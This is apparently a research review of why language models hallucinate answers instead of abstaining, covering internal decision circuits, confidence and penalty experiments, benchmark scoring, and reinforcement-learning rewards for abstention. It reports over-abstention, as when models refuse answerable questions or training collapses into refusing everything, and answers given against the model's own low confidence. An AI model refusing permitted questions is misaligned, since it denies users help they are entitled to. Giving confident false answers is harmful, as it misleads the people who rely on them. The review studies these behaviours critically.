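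Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model will probably answer. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, and it answered. In 97.6% of cases across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

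The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a failure of control, because the models answer despite internal signs that they should not.

But the models also abstained on 32% of the *answerable* questions. If the margin follows a normal distribution for each kind of question, an AUROC of 0.81 implies error rates of about 27% on both kinds at a balanced cut-off. So on average, the models' decisions were not much worse than the best the margin allows. A different cut-off would have reduced false answers only by adding needless abstentions.

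To find out where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues examined two types of component: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The search worked as follows:

1. They gave each component a gate that could reduce its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
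2. Starting from these settings, they added pressure to close every gate. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open anyway.
3. They went back to the same settings and added pressure to open every gate. They called a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed anyway.

Most gates followed the pressure. The components that resisted it made up between 2% and 12% of each network, and Nguyen and colleagues call them the commit-abstain circuit.

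In these circuits, the push towards answering usually came first. Even on unanswerable questions where the model went on to abstain, the contributions built up in favour of answering over the first 80% of the layers, before later layers pushed the margin sharply down. Where the model gave a false answer, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the correction was then too small to make it negative.

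Two further experiments complicate this account. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it also raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, the opposite of what the name suggests, and the AUROC of the margin fell by an average of 0.17. These components evidently help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so it is too simple to say that they push the model to answer and the later layers fail to stop them.

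The circuit contains information that the final margin loses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to choose between answering and abstaining based on each component's contribution. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. A network given an equal number of randomly chosen other components was right only about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. However, HaMI, an existing method that uses the model's activations more broadly, reached about 79%.

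Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%, while false answers to unanswerable questions, calculated from the published averages, fell only from about 30% to 25%. The added network therefore improves decisions about when to answer, but it reduces hallucination by much less than the 12.2-point gain.

### Familiar names and longer reasoning

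A model may also answer because it recognises a name. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced hallucinations to misfires in circuits that recognise people, places and other entities. If such a circuit marks a name as familiar, the model may answer instead of abstaining, even though it never learned the fact in question. This might have happened when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, since his name appears on many research papers, but that is a guess.

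Reasoning before answering does not reliably fix the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include false premises, missing details, outdated information and questions with no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't.

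This contrasts with the finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than models that do not reason at length. Reasoning may help a model report its confidence more accurately while also making it more likely to answer. But the studies tested different models on different kinds of question, so they don't establish that both changes occur in the same model.

### Stated confidence and penalties

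If a model's stated confidence guides its decisions, a higher penalty for errors should make it abstain more. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

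The models' abstention rates and stated confidence stayed nearly constant as the penalty rose. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what the models would have scored if they had answered only when their stated confidence exceeded the threshold. The table shows average scores, divided by 1 plus the penalty so that large penalties don't dominate. The HLE results cover penalties of 10 points or more, and the GPQA Diamond results, from a set of graduate-level questions, cover all penalties.

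| Model | HLE: own decisions | HLE: threshold applied | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.366 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.252 | 0.320 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.156 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.281 | 0.314 |

The improvements on HLE are large, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the models' confidence, because almost any rule that made the models answer less would have helped. A model that always abstained would have scored 0, and all ten models scored below that even with the threshold applied. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of 91% on HLE, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

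The GPQA results are better evidence that the models had useful information and did not act on it. GPT-5-mini's calibration error there was only about 9 percentage points, and applying the threshold improved the scores of all ten models.

The prompts may have contributed to the result, since both versions asked the model to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from the confidence that affects its decision. And a model whose abstention rate stays flat as the penalty changes may be ignoring the penalty but still using its confidence. For example, it could always abstain on the 5% of questions where it is least confident.

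### Offering abstention and setting a threshold

Moon separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold, testing 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt included a scoring rule that awarded t points for abstaining, which set the correctness threshold at t. Some conditions also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rates.

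| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at a higher threshold. In some cases, a model abstained on a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions.

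These models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate to compare it with. So Moon gave each model a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the model had to decide whether to give the answer. At 70%, it should answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The average rose to 0.18 in an abstract version without a question or an answer.

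Two larger models did better when Moon supplied the probability, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But with the extra line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 percentage points. A model that can apply a threshold to a number in the prompt evidently doesn't necessarily apply it to its own confidence.

Moon's results may not carry over to the most capable models. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

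### When the answer and the assessment disagree

Philosophers call an agent epistemically akratic if it believes something while judging that its evidence does not justify the belief. A model that gives an answer and then rates it 30% likely to be right resembles such an agent. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that withdrawing every answer the agent's own assessment rejects, to resolve this conflict, can make the agent worse, even if its assessments are usually accurate.

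Agolli imagines an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable evaluator has warned about each one. Only 100 rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, but the agent cannot access that signal when it assesses itself and relies on a separate check.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and approved by the self-assessment | 38 | 1 |
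| Kept, but rejected by the self-assessment | 57 | 44 |
| Given up, but approved by the self-assessment | 2 | 19 |
| Given up, and rejected by the self-assessment | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But withdrawing every conclusion it marks as unsound affects only the 101 that the agent would otherwise keep, and 57 of those are sound. If keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point and keeping an unsound one loses 1 point, the rule lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

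The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent's reported conclusions are scored with the same points, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 13 points, while checking them and reporting only the sound ones would score 36.8. This supports the idea that a flag can trigger a search instead of an abstention.

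When an agent's answer and its self-assessment disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which deserves more trust. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the claim, so in this case the agent should drop it. Training an agent until its conclusions and assessments agree would not solve this problem, since the agent could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded.

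The argument is sound for the agent it describes, but Agolli does not claim that any current model is such an agent. For the argument to apply to a model, the signal would have to track whether the model's reasoning was sound, and Agolli knows of no study that has measured this. It is also unclear whether a model believes the answers it gives, or whether a low stated confidence means that it judges the answer to be unjustified.

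The models that Wang and colleagues tested would have scored better if they had followed their stated confidence. Their decisions to answer against it were therefore, on the whole, mistakes, and there was no sign that better hidden information justified them.

### Weak, ignored or outweighed

A model may give a wrong answer when it could have abstained for three main reasons. Its signal may be too weak to identify the error, its decision may not draw on the signal, or something else, such as a strong tendency to answer, may outweigh the signal. One way to distinguish these is to let the model choose when to abstain, then compare the answers it gives with those that a cut-off on its signal would keep, with the cut-off set to keep the same number of answers. If the cut-off keeps more right answers, the model is not making full use of the signal. If it keeps about as many, the model is using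 the signal about as well as it can, and any remaining problem lies in how often it answers or in the signal itself.

The evidence suggests that GPT-4o only partly used its signal. Its confidence clearly affected when it abstained, and 69% of the answers it gave were right. If its confidence was as informative as on the separate questions, using a confidence cut-off to choose the same share of questions to answer would have raised that to at least 81%. Results from the network that reads the commit-abstain circuit also suggest incomplete use of the signal, at least for unanswerable questions.

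Moon's small models had a different problem. They answered only 7% to 9% of the questions when the prompt included the line about "I abstain". Using P(True) to select the same share of answers gave accuracy 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the models' own choices, a difference that could be due to chance. But at t = 0.5, a cut-off on P(True) would have let them answer 46% of the questions, with 71% of those answers right. The models chose reasonably well which questions to answer but answered far too few, so the prompt's wording had more effect than their confidence on how many they answered.

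That comparison gives P(True) an advantage, because Moon converted the P(True) scores into probabilities using graded answers to the same questions. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects, the cut-off at t = 0.75 did worse than abstaining on every question.

In other cases, the signal itself is too weak. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 on the multiple-choice questions, so following it more closely would not have prevented many errors without also losing many right answers. Following confidence also doesn't prevent an error that a model repeats confidently, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

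A weak signal cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai instead of abstaining. In the multiple-choice experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a DeepSeek model from the same family abstained more when its confidence was low, and its confidence and the stated threshold had more equal weight in its decisions than in those of the other three models. It is therefore more likely that a tendency to answer outweighed the signal in the birthday case than that the signal had no effect. A direct test would be to ask DeepSeek-V3 for many people's birthdays, several times each, and check whether it abstains more often for the people whose dates vary between answers.

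## How scoring and training change abstention

Models may answer too readily because of how developers score and train them. Most benchmarks give credit only for right answers, so a model scores at least as well by guessing as by abstaining. Researchers have tried to change this by telling the model in the prompt that wrong answers will be penalized, and by rewarding abstention in training. Both can reduce false answers. Some training methods also make a model better at choosing which questions to answer, while others mainly make it answer fewer questions.

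### Why guessing pays

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the question and whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because at least one possible reply has some chance of being right.

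When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a model gains nothing by abstaining, even with a perfect error detector. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right, it scores 60 whether it gives its 40 wrong answers or withholds them. If the detector also flags some right answers, withholding those lowers the score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this affects how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and the models they release. They compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with no instruction and then with a prompt in which only right answers earned credit and the model was to give its best guess. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

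| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini is the more accurate of the two with the instruction. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess.

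GPT-5-mini also chose well when to abstain. The instruction to guess made it answer about 62% more of the questions, but only about 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

### What popular benchmarks give credit for

To find out how common accuracy-only scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, maths tests, and SWE-bench, where answering "I don't know" when asked to fix a software bug scores the same as submitting a broken fix.

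The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply gets 3 or 4 points if it doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a reply with made-up facts.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of 0.

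The survey is better evidence of how the field scores models than of how much each benchmark encourages hallucination. IFEval, for example, checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so abstaining would hardly make sense there. Some less prominent tests do give credit for answering "I don't know." In the Bias Benchmark for QA, that is the right answer to many questions, such as one that asks which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb but mentions only their religions.

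### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question includes its scoring rule. With t = 0.75, for example, the prompt would include the rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. A model can then guess when a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining, and abstain when it scores much lower.

In February 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds t of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties L of 0, 1, 3 and 9). They also tested the consistency check described earlier, in which a model whose two answers disagree abstains, or picks the better one if the prompt sets t = 0.

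The table shows the average score without the check, followed by an arrow and the average score with it. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
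| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. When the prompt states the scoring, the check improves every model's score at all four penalties.

Stating the penalty, even without the check, raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.20 at L = 1. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about as much from stating the penalty as from the check alone, which requires two answers and a comparison.

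Even when the prompt stated the penalty, all four models scored below 0 at L = 3 and L = 9 without the check. Agreement between two answers isn't always strong enough evidence to justify answering, either. When the prompt didn't state the scoring, about 87% of the answers from Gemini 3 Pro that passed the check were right. That is above the 75% threshold at L = 3 but below the 90% threshold at L = 9. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 63%, which is below both thresholds.

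The experiment used one set of short factual questions and default settings, and Kalai and colleagues say it is not a controlled comparison of the models. One model's version is also uncertain, because *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. That uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between scoring rules, since each model is compared with itself.

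The experiment also doesn't show how strongly leaderboards influence the models that companies release. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without any instruction, and GPT-5-mini on nearly two thirds. Their developers evidently allowed this even though abstention lowers accuracy on tests like SimpleQA.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning tests the incentive argument more directly because researchers can set the reward. In the popular method GRPO, a model answers each question several times. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It weights each answer by its advantage, (r − mean)/sd, where r is the answer's reward, and mean and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question.

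*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the results over four sets of factual questions. Both give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for abstaining, while the ternary reward gives 0.

Suppose a model answers a question twice, first with "I don't know" and then wrongly. With the binary reward, both replies get −1, so training favours neither. With the ternary reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the second answer had been right, training would have pushed the model away from abstaining.

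| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention and increased false answers, as the incentive argument predicts. The ternary reward cut false answers by more than half. It also raised the share of the model's answers that were right to 60% (last column), whereas abstaining more often at random would have left that share at about 38%.

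### Choosing the size of the reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so if abstaining earns r, a model should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2.

Two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, were trained on medical exam questions with four answer options plus "I don't know". The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

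| Reward for abstaining | Answer if p is above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At −0.5, neither model abstained at all. Never abstaining is the best policy under this reward, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, Qwen became more selective. When it could abstain, 71% of its answers were right before training and 82% afterwards. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 65.4% to 48.0%.

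Granite abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, probably because training failed and not because this was the best policy. When the reward was 0, it had answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Those answers would have earned an average of 0.43 points each, more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

Training can also fail in the opposite direction. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems before training, so the reward had hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

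To get around this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on maths, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors with a small loss of accuracy, compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model that never abstained, it got 31 percentage points fewer problems right and 8 points fewer wrong. By that comparison, its abstention was worse than random, because a smaller share of the answers it gave were right (57% against 66%).

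The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The collapse to 100% abstention is too large to be sampling error.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can end in complete abstention. Early in training, a model's sampled replies to many questions include only wrong answers and a few abstentions. If abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, training then pushes the model to abstain. If the model ends up abstaining on everything, all the replies to each question get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. In the paper's experiments, models reached complete abstention fastest when training used small batches of questions.

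Their method changes the reward according to whether the model has shown that it can answer the question:

- If at least one of the sampled answers is right, right answers get +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both get −1.
- If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

The first stage of training applies this reward to half of the questions and rewards only accuracy on the other half, so that the model learns to recall more facts before it learns to abstain. The second stage applies the new reward to all questions. When the first stage rewarded only accuracy, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

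The reward penalizes abstention even if only one of the sampled answers was right, so it can encourage answers that are probably wrong. It does not correspond to any fixed confidence threshold, so a user who wanted answers only above 75% confidence would need a different rule.

### Fewer errors, or only fewer answers?

An older approach, called R-Tuning, is to fine-tune a model on examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model in the usual way, by minimising −log p(y|x), where x is the question and y is the reference answer or its replacement.

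On Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning led to nearly as much abstention as the ternary reward (47% of questions). But only 37% of the answers the model gave were right, about the same as before training, so on average R-Tuning did no better than random abstention. It worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of given answers that were right rose from 27% to 46%, although the ternary reward raised it to 59%.

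Gao and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to new tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, which contains general-knowledge questions, and tested it on that dataset and three others. The table shows results for NaturalQuestions and ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions. "Right" and "wrong" are shares of all questions, and "precision" is the share of right answers among the questions the model answered.

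| Training method | NaturalQuestions: right | Wrong | Precision | ARC-Challenge: right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 41% | 81.7% | 18.0% | 82% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 57% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 84% |
| Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 56% | 82.4% | 17.6% | 82% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 75% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 88% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 72% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 88% |

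After R-Tuning, the model abstained on 88% of the science questions, but its precision rose by only about two percentage points. It had mostly learned to refuse, and had become only slightly better at recognising its errors. KARL and the ternary reward transferred much better. On biomedical questions, KARL reduced wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5%, while right answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. With the ternary reward, right answers fell to 39.0%.

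Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces hallucination while maintaining accuracy. This is true relative to the untrained model, but KARL's training also makes the model more accurate. Compared with training for accuracy only, KARL lowered the share of wrong answers on NaturalQuestions by 27.0 points and the share of right answers by 13.6 points. In effect, about a third of its abstentions replaced right answers. That is still much better than abstaining at random, which would have removed more right answers than wrong ones, and it is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half the reward for a right one.

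In the table, accuracy-only training reduced false answers on NaturalQuestions from 55.3% to 43.7%, because the untrained model rarely abstained and the trained one gave more right answers. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the untrained model abstained more often, and accuracy-only training increased false answers. Whether such training increases hallucination therefore depends partly on how often the model abstained before training.

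*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model could maximise this reward by abstaining on every question, so the training also penalises it for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. With a moderate penalty, the model kept its accuracy when it had to answer, and when it could abstain, it did so mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

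*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how the model's sampled answers to a question turn out. The adjusted reward beat a fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets without lowering accuracy, but that is barely more than half, so it's weak evidence that the adjustment helps in general.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

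R = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

Under this reward, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a reward of 0, even though its confidence is perfectly accurate.

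Not every proper loss has this property. If the logarithmic loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong would receive a higher reward, 0, if given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on that task and six others, including trivia, maths and science. The table compares its confidence with that of the same model trained only for accuracy.

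| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy training, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence training, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

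Accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of training, at 62% to 63% on HotpotQA and 54% to 56% on the new tasks.

On HotpotQA, the new reward improved the model's stated confidence more than its underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model trained only for accuracy could not state a useful confidence, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the new reward. On the new tasks, however, the stated confidence was better than both those probabilities and a separate classifier trained on graded answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty may help, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

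This training does not by itself reduce false answers, because the model still answers every question. A developer would have to add a cut-off so that answers with low stated confidence are withheld. On the new tasks, the stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, so a cut-off at 75% would not reliably select answers that are right at least 75% of the time.

### How often recent models guess

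The scores in the four-model experiment also show how often each model was wrong. With no penalty, the score is the share of questions answered correctly. With L = 1, it is that share minus the share answered wrongly. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. The table shows this share for the prompts that did not mention scoring. The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

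| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro had high accuracy and gave the fewest false answers of the four, but it had the highest hallucination rate by the last measure because it almost never abstained on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

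*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge in many fields, reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. The only denominator that fits the hallucination rate is the number of questions not answered correctly. The rate can't be a share of all questions, because the two figures add up to more than 100%, or a share of the answers given, because at least 39% of those were right. The other columns of the next table follow from this denominator.

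| Model | Right | Reported hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the fewest false answers and by far the lowest reported hallucination rate, but the rate was low because the model rarely answered. When it did answer, its answers were about as likely to be false as GPT-5's.

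Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports that GPT-5.5, a later model, had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on the same benchmark. The blog takes these figures from another website, so they deserve some caution. If they are correct, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, a smaller share than GPT-5 did, although its reported hallucination rate is higher.

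The blog also miscalculates GPT-5.5's ratio of false answers to right ones. It divides 86% by 57% to get 1.51, but the two percentages have different denominators, and the actual ratio would be about 0.65.

### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains withholds guesses that some people would want. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for a best guess. If its other answers stayed the same, about 27% of the guesses it had withheld were right. Someone who can check an answer in a few seconds may well prefer such a guess to "I don't know", but a patient asking about a drug dose probably would not.

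No single penalty for errors suits both. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by noting that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false figure for how many people an elevator can hold. They acknowledge that users rarely say how much harm an error would do, so tests that don't tell the model how errors are scored are closer to ordinary use. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly might still misjudge the stakes when nobody states them.

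Treating every reply as either an answer or an abstention also leaves out useful replies in between. "I would guess 1912, but I'm not sure" gives the user both a guess and a warning, and scoring it as a plain answer or an abstention ignores one of them. Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to account for such replies, but their scoring does not cover them.

Defenders of accuracy scores can also argue that obscure facts are a small part of what people use models for. As Live in the Future points out, a model that often hallucinates on questions at the edge of its knowledge may not do so as often when it summarises a document or writes code. This is a good reason not to rank models solely by their hallucination rate on such questions, but a weaker reason to give no credit for abstaining, since people sometimes ask about obscure facts and may not recognise a false answer.

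Accuracy is still a useful measure of what a model knows if every model gets the same instruction to guess. Kalai and colleagues would keep it alongside scores that penalize wrong answers more heavily. A model would then have to do well both when it should guess and when it should abstain.
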